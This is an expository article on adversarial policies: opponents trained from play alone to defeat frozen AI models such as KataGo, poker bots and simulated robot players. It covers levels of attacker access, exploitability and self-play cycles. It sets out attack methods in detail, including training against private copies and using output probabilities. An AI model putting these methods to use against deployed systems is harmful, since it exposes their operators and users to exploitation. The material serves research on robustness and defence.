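# Black-box adversarial policy attacks: training an opponent against a fixed model from its outputs alone

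## Frozen models, adversaries and kinds of access

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular AI model fail, and it may be poor at everything else. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained one against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In one game they published, an opponent that human amateurs can beat defeated KataGo by capturing a large ring of its stones, even though KataGo was searching far more deeply than it needs to outplay any human.

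A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In current systems it is usually a neural network that gives a probability for each available action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. In *reinforcement learning*, a common way to train such a network, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, such as +1 for a win, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. For games, developers often use *self-play*, in which the model trains by playing against itself or its earlier versions, so its opponents improve as it does.

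The *victim* is the model under attack, and the *adversary* is the agent the attacker trains to make the victim fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) framed the interaction in *Adversarial Policies* as a two-player Markov game, M = (S, (Aα, Aν), T, (Rα, Rν)), and Wang and colleagues later used the same framing. S is the set of possible states of the shared world. Aα and Aν are the actions available to the adversary and the victim, T gives the probability of each next state once both have acted, and Rα and Rν are their rewards.

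A game is *zero-sum* when Rα = −Rν, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Go is zero-sum, but driving is not, since two cars can both crash. In a zero-sum game, rewarding the attacker for winning also rewards it for the victim's failure. In other games, the attacker has to construct a reward for the victim's failure. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) treated the victim's real reward as private, so they scored visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victim and delay to its task.

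### Legal actions and altered inputs

The better-known attack on neural networks changes the input. An *adversarial example* is an input, typically an image, that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the model's answer. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that maximises the model's error J(x + δ, y; θ), where x is the original input, y is the right answer and θ is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. No entry of δ may be larger in size than a small limit ε.

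*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) applied this idea to trained agents. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou add small perturbations to each team member's observations, so that two agents trying to intercept the same target may perceive it in different places.

All of this assumes that the attacker can directly alter the victim's input. Andam and colleagues assume the attacker has this power, which they liken to intercepting a data link or spoofing GPS. Gleave and colleagues argued that an attacker usually lacks it. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving in physically possible ways, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders to an exchange, where they will appear in the data feed that a rival's program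 reads, but cannot edit other traders' orders.

An adversarial policy stays within those limits. It takes only actions that the rules or the physics allow, and the victim observes the consequences as it would anything else. Gong, Yang and colleagues write in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* that altering inputs requires hacking into the system, for instance the game engine, whereas an adversarial policy requires control of one player.

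Researchers have tried both kinds of attack on KataGo. Lan and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding two chosen moves to a board could make KataGo play badly when it searched little. Wang and colleagues considered this attack unrealistic because the altered game record implies that KataGo had just chosen a poor move, and because an attacker who can dictate an opponent's moves could simply make it resign.

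This distinction is not always clear. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) describes an attacker who puts a patch on one agent's camera so that its misguided actions disrupt the others. The patch alters that agent's input, but the other agents observe only ordinary behaviour. Peng and colleagues take the opposite approach and train bystanders, which take no part in the victim's task and affect the victim only through their shared surroundings.

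### The ladder of access

How hard an attack is depends heavily on what the attacker can get from the victim. This access can be divided into four levels, each including everything the lower levels offer.

At the lowest level of access, the attacker sees *moves only*, in a limited number of encounters with the deployed system. Anyone who plays a Go program on a public server has this level of access. So does an attacker who trains an adversary against one system and then tries it on another, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested an adversary trained against KataGo on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

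The next level up is *unlimited play against a private copy*. The attacker still sees only what the victim does, but can start another game whenever the last one ends. Gleave and colleagues assumed this level of access, with no view of the victim's weights or internal activity. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience (their adversaries trained for 20 million time steps), so unlimited play is an important part of that assumption.

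The third level of access adds *output probabilities on any input*. The attacker can give the victim's network any position, including one that no game has reached, and see how likely each move is. Wang and colleagues had this access, and their adversary used it to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. Tseng, McLean and colleagues used the same access in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) to attack later versions of KataGo that had been trained against the attack. They state that the attacker cannot take gradients through the victim, meaning it cannot use the network's weights to calculate how a small change in the input would change the output.

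An attacker with the most access has the model's weights and can read every internal signal. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that could read the victim's internal activations at each step of a simulated football game. The best of these did as well after 5 million steps as an adversary without that access did after 50 million. They add that a model's developers are generally the ones who have its weights, so this access is more useful for finding faults than for exploiting them. Publishing the weights removes the developers' advantage by giving attackers the same access.

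An attack's level of access describes what it uses, which can be less than what the attacker has. KataGo's weights are public, so Wang and colleagues could have started their adversary from a copy of them. But they started from random weights because their rules for the attack excluded access to the victim's weights.

### What authors mean by "black-box"

The usual labels do not match these levels of access. Gleave and colleagues call training by play against a fixed victim black-box. Gong and colleagues call it "purely black-box" because the victim's parameters are unavailable, although their method also assumes that the attacker knows the victim's rewards. Wang and colleagues call their access gray-box and reserve "an extreme case of a black-box attack" for transfer to a victim the adversary has never played against.

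Casper and colleagues call all their better-informed adversaries "white-box". One of these sees only the victim's action probabilities and its current estimate of its future reward, which is much closer to Wang and colleagues' gray-box access than to having the weights. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* uses these terms most loosely. One of its "black-box" attackers knows the training environment, the learning algorithm and the network's architecture, and lacks only the random initialization.

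Most of the confusion about these terms comes from output probabilities. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classifies an attacker who obtains labels or confidence scores through ordinary queries as black-box, and one who knows the architecture but not the parameters as gray-box. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) also treats access to probabilities as black-box, but classifies access to logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities, as gray-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which concerns outside testers rather than attackers, classifies access to log-probabilities as gray-box, along with access to hidden activations and permission to retrain the model on custom data. The label "black-box" therefore establishes little more than that the attacker did not use the weights.

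### Frozen weights and private copies

A *frozen* model is one whose weights do not change during the attack, which makes training an adversary against it far simpler. A frozen model may still act randomly. Gleave and colleagues' victims sampled their actions, but always from the same probabilities in the same situation.

Gleave and colleagues note that standard practice in safety-critical systems is to validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce untested faults. Gong and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which would be driving in traffic with untested changes if it updated its policy on the road. Recent research, including *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, still assumes that the deployed model is frozen.

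The drawback of freezing a model is that an attacker can train against a target that doesn't change. Wang and colleagues mention an everyday example from online Go servers, where people can play an unchanged program repeatedly and adjust their strategy.

The target is most exposed when the attacker can run a private copy of it. Anyone can download KataGo, including networks from throughout its training. An attacker can also run a commercial Go program installed on their own computer, or an open-weight language model if they have the hardware. On a private copy, an adversary can play the roughly one million training games that Wang and colleagues' strongest adversary needed, without the operators of public systems seeing any of them.

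*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines closed-weight models as models that outsiders can reach only through an API (an interface for sending requests to the company's servers) or something similar. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) observed that the most powerful generative models were closed-weight. Because the company can cap or charge for queries, Casper and colleagues assume that an attacker's training time may be short. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead learn an attack on an open system and carry it over to a closed one.

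### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the empty points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group *captures* it and takes its stones off the board. A ring-shaped group is captured when it has no liberties left inside or outside the ring. The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position.

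A group is *alive* if the opponent cannot capture it against correct play. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. KataGo's published rules define a stricter condition, *pass-alive*, for a group that the opponent could not capture even with any number of moves in a row.

A player may *pass* instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified form of the Tromp–Taylor rules, which John Tromp sets out in *The game of Go*. Players score one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point that connects only to their colour. In these matches, White also received a fixed bonus of 6.5 points for moving second.

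People usually finish a game by agreeing which stones are doomed and removing them before they count. Tromp–Taylor scoring doesn't need this agreement. If a doomed white stone is left inside Black's area, the empty points connected to it count for neither side until Black captures the stone. A program that passes too early can therefore lose a game that two human players would have scored as a win. The modified rules make an exception inside pass-alive territory, where doomed stones are removed automatically.

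A weaker player can take Black with *handicap stones*, which are extra moves before White's first. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional with nine handicap stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

### Tree search and visits

The two main outputs of KataGo's network are a policy, which gives a probability for each next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. David Wu, who created the program, described its training in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). The program plays against itself, using *Monte Carlo tree search* to pick moves. The network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict who won.

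The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each round starts from the current board and walks down the tree. At a position x where it is the program's own turn, the walk goes to the next position c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average value found so far in the branch below c, P(c) is the policy's probability for the move that leads there, S is the number of positions already in a branch, and α is a constant, 1.1 in Wu's account. The first term favours moves with a high average value so far, while the second favours moves that have a high policy probability and have been searched little.

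Suppose the branches below x hold 100 positions. A move with value 0.6, probability 0.5 and 60 positions scores about 0.69, while one with value 0.5, probability 0.2 and 4 positions scores 0.94, so the search explores the second move next. At the opponent's turns, the search follows the branch that is worst for the program, using the program's own network for the probabilities. In effect, KataGo searches as if every opponent were another KataGo. When the search budget runs out, the program favours the move with the largest branch.

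*Visits* are the number of positions the program examines before each move, and more visits make it stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays at the level of a weak professional without search, ranks among the world's top 500 players at 8 visits, and is superhuman above 128. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold at 64 visits for a later network. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

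Wang and colleagues calculate ratings by linking results between different programs and human players. They therefore assume that playing strength is a single scale, so that a player who beats strong opponents also beats weaker ones. This assumption fails for an opponent that defeats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

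## Why a frozen model can be learned against

Competitive games are hard to learn partly because the opponent keeps changing. Because a frozen victim doesn't change, an adversary can learn its behavior the same way it learns the physics of a simulator or the rules of Go.

### The victim becomes part of the environment

In the Markov game that Gleave and colleagues use, s is the current state, a is the adversary's action, b is the victim's action and s′ is the next state. The transition probability is T(s′ | s, a, b), and the adversary's reward is Rα(s, a, b, s′). The adversary tries to maximise the expected sum of γᵗ · Rα over all steps t, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

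Both T and Rα depend on b, which the adversary does not control. But a frozen victim picks b with fixed probabilities πν(b | s), so it is possible to average over its choices:

Tα(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b πν(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

rα(s, a) = Σ_b πν(b | s) · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a, b) · Rα(s, a, b, s′)

Σ_b sums over all the victim's actions, and Σ_s′ sums over all possible next states. The first formula gives the probability of reaching s′ after the adversary plays a. For each action the victim might choose, it multiplies the probability that the action leads to s′ by the probability that the victim chooses it, then adds the results. The second formula calculates the expected reward in the same way.

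Suppose the adversary is driving a car and drifts towards the victim's lane. The victim brakes 90% of the time, which always avoids a collision, and swerves 10% of the time, which causes a collision in half of those cases. Then Tα(collision | s, drift) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The adversary can treat drifting as an action that leads to a collision 5% of the time, without knowing anything about braking or swerving.

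The victim's action no longer appears on the left of either formula, so the adversary faces a *Markov decision process*, the single-agent problem that reinforcement learning algorithms solve. Go fits the same form if each step consists of the adversary's move and the victim's reply. A finite Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. Poker players vary their play because their opponents adapt, but a frozen victim doesn't adapt, so the adversary has no such reason to be unpredictable.

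The result also holds in more complicated settings. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) proves it for teams whose members see only part of the state, where the victims' fixed behaviour also affects what each adversary observes. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an attacker faces a Markov decision process against any fixed victim policy, and can simulate that process if it can watch the victim interact with the environment.

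### Sampled play is enough

An attacker who knows the rules of Go knows T but still cannot calculate Tα, because πν is hidden. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the attacker has to solve a reinforcement learning problem. Reinforcement learning needs only examples of states, actions, next states and rewards, not the formulas that generate them. Every step of play against the victim supplies one example, in which the state after the victim acts is a random draw from Tα. Over many games, outcomes appear roughly in proportion to their probabilities, so the attacker can estimate averages from play without calculating Tα.

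The victim's weights affect the adversary only through the probabilities πν. Two victims with different networks but the same probabilities in every state would give the adversary identical experience. Access to the weights can make it faster to find a good adversary, but it doesn't change how well the best possible adversary would do.

The argument depends on the victim's policy πν staying fixed. If the victim learned during the attack, the transition function Tα would change too, and the adversary's earlier games would no longer reflect the dynamics it faced.

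### Victims with memory

A model with frozen weights can still have memory. In three of the four robot games that Gleave and colleagues studied, the victims were LSTMs, networks that carry information forward from one time step to the next. Such a victim may act differently in the same state s depending on what happened earlier, so the probabilities πν(b | s) do not fully describe its behavior.

If the victim has memory, m, we can count it as part of the state. The victim then acts with probabilities πν(b | s, m), and because a fixed rule updates m, the combined state (s, m) has fixed transition probabilities. The problem still has only one learner. It is harder because the adversary cannot see m, but the adversary can base its actions on the events that shaped m. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) defines policies this way, as functions of everything a player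 has observed so far.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors bot always plays whatever would have beaten its adversary's previous throw. After the adversary plays paper, the bot plays scissors, so the adversary should play rock. The bot then plays paper, so the adversary should play scissors, and so on. An adversary that remembers its own last throw wins every round after the first. One that only counted the bot's throws in those games would learn nothing, because the bot plays rock, paper and scissors equally often.

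### Best response and exploitability

Let u(πα, πν) be the adversary's expected total reward when it plays policy πα against the victim's policy πν. A *best response* is a policy that makes this as large as possible:

BR(πν) = argmax over πα of u(πα, πν)

A best response only has to do well against one victim.

*Exploitability* is the amount by which a best response to the victim outscores v\*, the most that any adversary can expect against perfect play:

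Exploitability(πν) = u(BR(πν), πν) − v\*

v\* = min over π of [max over πα of u(πα, π)]

The inner maximum in v\* is the best adversary's score against a policy π, and the outer minimum picks the π that keeps this score lowest. In a zero-sum game, no opponent can score more than v\* against a policy with zero exploitability. This guarantee is less useful in games that are not zero-sum. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity such as driving.

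Nobody knows v\* for full-size Go, so Timbers and colleagues average the victim's results from playing each side. The two v\* terms cancel because one side's v\* is the negative of the other's.

### A biased rock-paper-scissors bot

Consider a bot that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The adversary's expected score per game depends on its own throw:

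- Paper: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25
- Rock: 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0
- Scissors: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

The best response is to play paper every time. Since v\* is 0 in this game, the bot's exploitability is 0.25 points a game.

The bias is easy to see in 100 games, where the bot plays rock about 50 times. A bot that chose evenly would average 33, with a standard deviation of 4.7, and would reach 50 or more in only about four of every 10,000 sets of 100 games. An adversary doesn't have to count the throws, because a learning algorithm can act on the score alone. If the adversary plays paper 100 times, it scores 25 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8.3.

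Against a rock-paper-scissors bot that plays each throw with probability 1/3, every throw scores 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 on average, so an adversary cannot learn a winning strategy however long it plays. But the bot also cannot take advantage of weak opponents, and on average only breaks even against someone who always plays paper.

Rock-paper-scissors has one situation and three actions, whereas Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions. A Go adversary cannot try every move in every position, so it needs a neural network that generalises from the positions it has seen. The search is therefore slower and less certain, but the problem has the same form as in rock-paper-scissors.

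### Why a failed search proves little

No adversary can score higher against the victim than a best response, so an adversary's score is a *lower bound* on the victim's exploitability, which may be much higher. If an attacker searches for a winning adversary and finds none, the bound is uninformative, because the victim may be robust or the attacker may have used the wrong method or stopped too early.

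Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested a poker bot whose strategy was computed for only a few bet sizes. An adversary limited to the same bet sizes lost 0.54 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). An exact calculation showed that a best response under the same limit would have won 0.09, so the search had missed a weakness. When allowed 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds, the adversary won 2.4 big blinds per hand.

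### Measurements in poker

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and five shared cards are revealed over four rounds of betting. Researchers can calculate exact best responses in the *limit* version, which has fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points. The *no-limit* version has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for an exact calculation.

Lisý and Bowling's method, local best response, looks just one action ahead. It tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 private hands the bot could hold. Whenever the bot acts, the method multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the bot would act that way with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This requires the bot's action probabilities for hands it does not hold, which is more access than an ordinary opponent has.

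The method then values each possible raise on the assumption that, if the bot doesn't fold immediately, nobody bets again:

U(a) = f · P + (1 − f) · [w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · (c + a)]

P is the number of chips in the pot, a is the size of the raise, and c is what the adversary must add to match the bot's last bet. The bot folds with probability f, and w is the adversary's chance of winning if it doesn't. If P = 10, a = 10, c = 0, f = 0.5 and w = 0.3, the raise is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5 chips on average, even though the adversary would usually lose if the bot called.

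Lisý and Bowling tested four bots from an annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. The top three had differed by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand in their matches against each other. Against local best response, all four bots lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, compared with 0.75 for a player who folds every hand.

Much of the weakness came from the bots treating groups of similar hands as identical to simplify the game. The bots lost heavily even when the adversary used only bet sizes they were designed to handle.

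These figures depend considerably on the details of the search. With all 56 bet sizes available from the first round, local best response won 0.76 big blinds per hand against Slumbot, the 2016 runner-up. When it could bet only in the last two rounds, it won 3.76. Lisý and Bowling attribute the difference to the method being greedy, since it places large bets before it has much information about the bot's hand.

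### Measurements in Go

Local best response relies on rules of thumb specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced these with a neural network that learns how good each situation is for the adversary, combined with a tree search that uses the victim's policy when it is the victim's turn. They tested the method on games small enough to calculate the best possible reward exactly, and it usually achieved at least 95% of that reward.

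They then applied it to Go, against their own versions of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. They trained the adversary directly against two versions that searched with 800 simulations per move, and it won about 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, both average scores are negative, so we can't tell from them whether the victims are exploitable.

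Timbers and colleagues then trained the adversary first against a victim that barely searched, and increased the victim's search in stages. They report results of around 90% with this curriculum. Wang and colleagues estimated from the published curves that the win rate was 90% against a victim without search and 65% at 800 visits. A 65% win rate corresponds to an average score of 0.3 per game. The victims already had the weakness, but an adversary that starts out losing nearly every game gets little information about what works.

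Wang and colleagues estimate that the AlphaZero victim at 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman, so it is not certain that this experiment exploited a superhuman player.

During its search, the adversary used AlphaZero's raw network policy to predict replies. The real victim also searched before moving, so these predictions were sometimes wrong. The bound is still valid because the win rates come from games against the real victim. Timbers and colleagues note that an attacker who sees only the victim's actions could estimate its move probabilities by asking it for a move repeatedly, or train a second network to imitate it. Either method would probably weaken the adversary, but any win rate it achieved against the real victim would still give a valid bound.

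Systems can also rank differently on exploitability than in head-to-head play. One of the two AlphaZero versions won 23% of its games against the other but was less exploitable. Lisý and Bowling found that a bot called Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot, which had beaten it in competition. A developer who picks the version that wins more games may therefore pick the one that is easier to attack.

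Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a toy version of the game, Timbers and colleagues compared a policy that always folds with a rough approximation of perfect play. Their exploitabilities were almost identical, at 1 and 1.01, but the second policy was harder to learn to exploit.

### Can self-play remove the weaknesses?

There is good reason to hope that self-play will expose and correct a model's weaknesses, because its opponent is always being trained to beat it. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument. They expect self-play to have found the easy exploits already, leaving an attacker with the difficult ones.

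Some idealised versions of self-play converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy has zero exploitability. In fictitious play, for example, each player repeatedly finds an exact best response to the average of the other's past play. In rock-paper-scissors, these averages approach a third for each throw.

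In rock-paper-scissors, if each new version finds a best response only to the latest one, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, rock replaces scissors, and the cycle repeats. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain that this procedure implicitly assumes *transitivity*, meaning that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions.

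They write the result between players v and w as φ(v, w), which is positive when v has the advantage. A game is transitive in their sense if some rating f satisfies

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a purely cyclic game, each player's wins against some opponents cancel out its losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

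Adversarial policies could not exist in a purely transitive game. To do well against any fixed opponent, a player would have to maximise its overall strength, so the best response to every victim would be the strongest player. A weak player can beat a strong one only because of the cyclic part of the game.

In practice, self-play is also approximate. Training finds better responses rather than the best ones, and it covers only the kinds of play that occur in the model's own games. Timbers and colleagues point out that an opponent can take the model outside that range with legal moves.

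Games with known solutions show how far trained programs can fall short of perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and compared their moves with those of a perfect solver. The programs matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, and none of 60 games was free of mistakes. Some mismatches may be harmless, since the solver chooses quick wins over slow ones. But in the game they examined in detail, the position swung repeatedly between won, drawn and lost. In Chomp, where players take turns eating squares from a grid and try to avoid a poisoned corner, the programs matched the solver on only 47% to 61% of moves on rectangular boards.

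When Kong and colleagues added the solver's moves to the training on one of the Chomp boards, the network played all 60 games perfectly. So it was capable of perfect play on that board, but ordinary self-play had not taught it to play that way. No such solver exists for full-size Go.

### Do cycles disappear as players improve?

One could accept that games contain cycles and still hope that they matter less among strong players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argued that if height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at that skill level, the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. Middling players use many styles, each of which beats some others. Among the strongest players, few styles survive and skill decides most games.

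"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each beating the next. In the proof, each player uses the stones on half the board to spell out a code that identifies its strategy, and the two then play to a result fixed in advance for that pair. These strategies are terrible, which fits the paper's claim that most cycles lie far below expert level.

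The evidence for the narrow top is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled around 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by varying how deeply a search program looked ahead. They grouped the players that appear in the equilibrium of the whole sample into a first cluster, removed them, and repeated the process on the rest. Large clusters indicate many cycles. The clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the top. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

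This is reasonable evidence about players who are trying to play well, but much weaker evidence about adversaries, because nobody had trained the sampled search programs to exploit a particular opponent. The Go experiment also used a 3-by-3 board.

The measured shape of a game depends on which players are in the sample. If the sample contains only an expert program and an amateur, and the expert always wins, each forms its own cluster and the game looks perfectly transitive. If a third player is added that beats the expert and loses to the amateur, all three fall into a single cluster. Balduzzi and colleagues had made the general point a year earlier that a seemingly outclassed player may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

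Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warned that cycles may cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people. They cited the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 system, and the specialised opponents that exposed weaknesses in AlphaStar during its StarCraft II training. Wang and colleagues later found a cycle involving the superhuman Go program KataGo, which loses to their adversaries even though most amateurs can beat them. The spinning top is not a good reason to assume that a strong model is safe from an opponent trained against it, though it may still describe ordinary competition well.

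### A stronger player or an exploited weakness

An opponent that beats the victim might just be better at the game. Anyone with enough computing power could beat KataGo by training a copy for longer or letting it search more deeply, but Wang and colleagues count neither as an attack. They track how much computation their adversary uses and look for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and the third player beats the adversary.

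An adversary can beat the victim yet lose to a third player that the victim beats. This could not happen if playing strength were a single scale, so the adversary's success comes from something specific to the victim.

The biased rock-paper-scissors bot also loses to a strategy that is more exploitable than its own. Always playing paper beats the bot by 0.25 points a game, but loses every game to a player who always throws scissors. The bot beats that same player by 0.25 points a game. Constant paper has an exploitability of 1, four times the bot's.

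The test can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out. A Go professional who learned to exploit a program would beat both the program and amateurs, so no cycle would appear despite the weakness.

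## Adversaries trained by play alone in simulated robot games

The idea of training an adversary by play alone comes from simulated robotics. Gleave and colleagues attacked the players of four games that Trapit Bansal and colleagues published in 2018. The games run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and each player controls the joints of one robot.

- *You Shall Not Pass*: a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line, and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
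- *Kick and Defend*: a humanoid kicker takes a penalty against a humanoid goalie.
- *Sumo Humans*: two humanoids share a round arena, and a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.
- *Sumo Ants*: the same contest between four-legged robots.

Each victim receives the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints, but no camera images. A humanoid wrestler's only input about its opponent is therefore 24 numbers, which the opponent changes by moving.

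Bansal and colleagues had trained the victims by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The adversaries learned with the same type of algorithm. They received a reward only when a game ended, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so nothing in the reward favored strange behavior. The main difference from self-play was the fixed opponent.

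Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was less than 3% of the training its victim had received. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim from different random starts and kept the best. The five runs add up to about 15% of the least-trained victim's training. That total leaves out their earlier search for good training settings. Even so, the attack took much less computation than training the victim.

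### Winning from the floor

Gleave and colleagues report these win rates for the adversary and for a normal opponent. The normal opponent is whichever of Bansal's players did best against the same victim. The last column covers two controls, an opponent that moves at random and one that doesn't move.

| Game | Adversary plays | Adversary wins | Normal opponent wins | Random or motionless opponent wins |
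|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Blocker | 86% | 47% | Under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | Goalie | 93% | 80% | As often as 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | Wrestler | 63% | 71% | Under 1% |

The adversary gets these results in You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend without ever standing up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and in You Shall Not Pass the runner then falls over too. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, adds that the adversary doesn't touch the victim in either game, and that a person watching would not think it was hard to beat. A developer testing the victim by hand would probably not think of trying this.

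You Shall Not Pass is the clearest result. A motionless blocker also ends up on the floor, but the runner gets past it more than 99% of the time. Lying down is therefore not enough to stop the runner, and the adversary's particular posture must matter. The 93% result in Kick and Defend is less impressive than it looks, because the kicker often fails to score even against a goalie that does nothing.

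Falling loses the game in Sumo Humans, so the adversary can't lie down and learned to kneel in the middle of the arena instead. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less often than normal opponents did. Under Bansal's rules, a wrestler that falls before any contact gets a draw, but Gleave and colleagues changed this to a loss so that an adversary could win without touching its opponent.

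### Hiding the adversary from the victim

A runner might fall over near an adversary lying on the floor for two reasons. The adversary might be obstructing the runner in a way that is hard to see on video, or its unusual joint positions might cause the runner's network to choose bad actions.

To separate these explanations, Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" victim with the same body and weights as the original. Instead of the opponent's real joint positions, it always receives fixed values for a typical starting position. They then ran the same blockers against the masked and the original runner in You Shall Not Pass.

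| Runner | Adversary wins | Normal blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 86% | 47% |
| Masked | 1% | 78% |

Masking hurt the runner against the normal blocker, which gets in the way and is harder to avoid when the runner can't see it. Against the adversary, masking took the runner from losing 86% of its games to winning 99%. If the adversary had been winning by obstruction, masking should have hurt the runner there too. Masking changes only the inputs to the runner's network, so the adversary's advantage must come through those inputs.

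The results are also non-transitive. The adversary does far better than the normal blocker against a runner that can see its opponent, and far worse against one that can't. This is more surprising than it would be in rock-paper-scissors because the real sports seem close to transitive, with professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beating amateurs.

Masking isn't much use as a defence, since it makes the victim play worse against normal opponents, and most opponents are normal. Gleave and colleagues also retrained victims against the adversaries, which protected them from those adversaries but not from new ones.

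### What happens inside the victim

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victim's *activations*, the internal signals that its network computes on the way from observation to action. At each time step these formed a list of 128 numbers, h. The researchers collected them from games against a normal opponent and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a set of overlapping clouds:

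p(h) = Σₖ wₖ · N(h; μₖ, Σₖ)

There are 20 clouds. N is the normal distribution, μₖ is the centre of cloud k, Σₖ is its shape and wₖ is its share of the data. A low p(h) means the network is in a state it rarely enters during normal play.

Adversaries produced the least likely activations of any opponent. Activations from other normal opponents, which the model had not been fitted to, were mostly about as likely as those in fresh data from the original opponent, but in Sumo Humans they were as unlikely as those from a random opponent.

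Pushing the victim into unfamiliar situations explains at most part of the adversary's success. The victim's activations against a randomly moving opponent were only slightly more likely than those against the adversary, yet the random opponent almost never won in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. Most unfamiliar situations are harmless to these victims, and training the adversary finds the harmful ones.

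Gleave and colleagues expected victims to be more vulnerable when the opponent determines more of the numbers in their observations, as earlier researchers had found with image classifiers. The two sumo games fit this prediction. The adversary controls 24 numbers in Sumo Humans but only 15 in Sumo Ants, where it did poorly. This is weak evidence, since the two robots differ in other ways too, and a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple than a two-legged one.

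If the pattern is real, observing more makes a trained network more vulnerable. The network has only learned to use the kinds of observation that came up in training, and each extra input gives an opponent one more thing to manipulate. An ideal reasoner would never be worse off with extra information, because it could work out how much weight to give it.

### How repeatable the attack is

Later groups got much weaker results from the same method. Wu, Guo and colleagues reran it on You Shall Not Pass for *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and reached a win rate just above 50%, compared with the 86% that Gleave and colleagues had reported.

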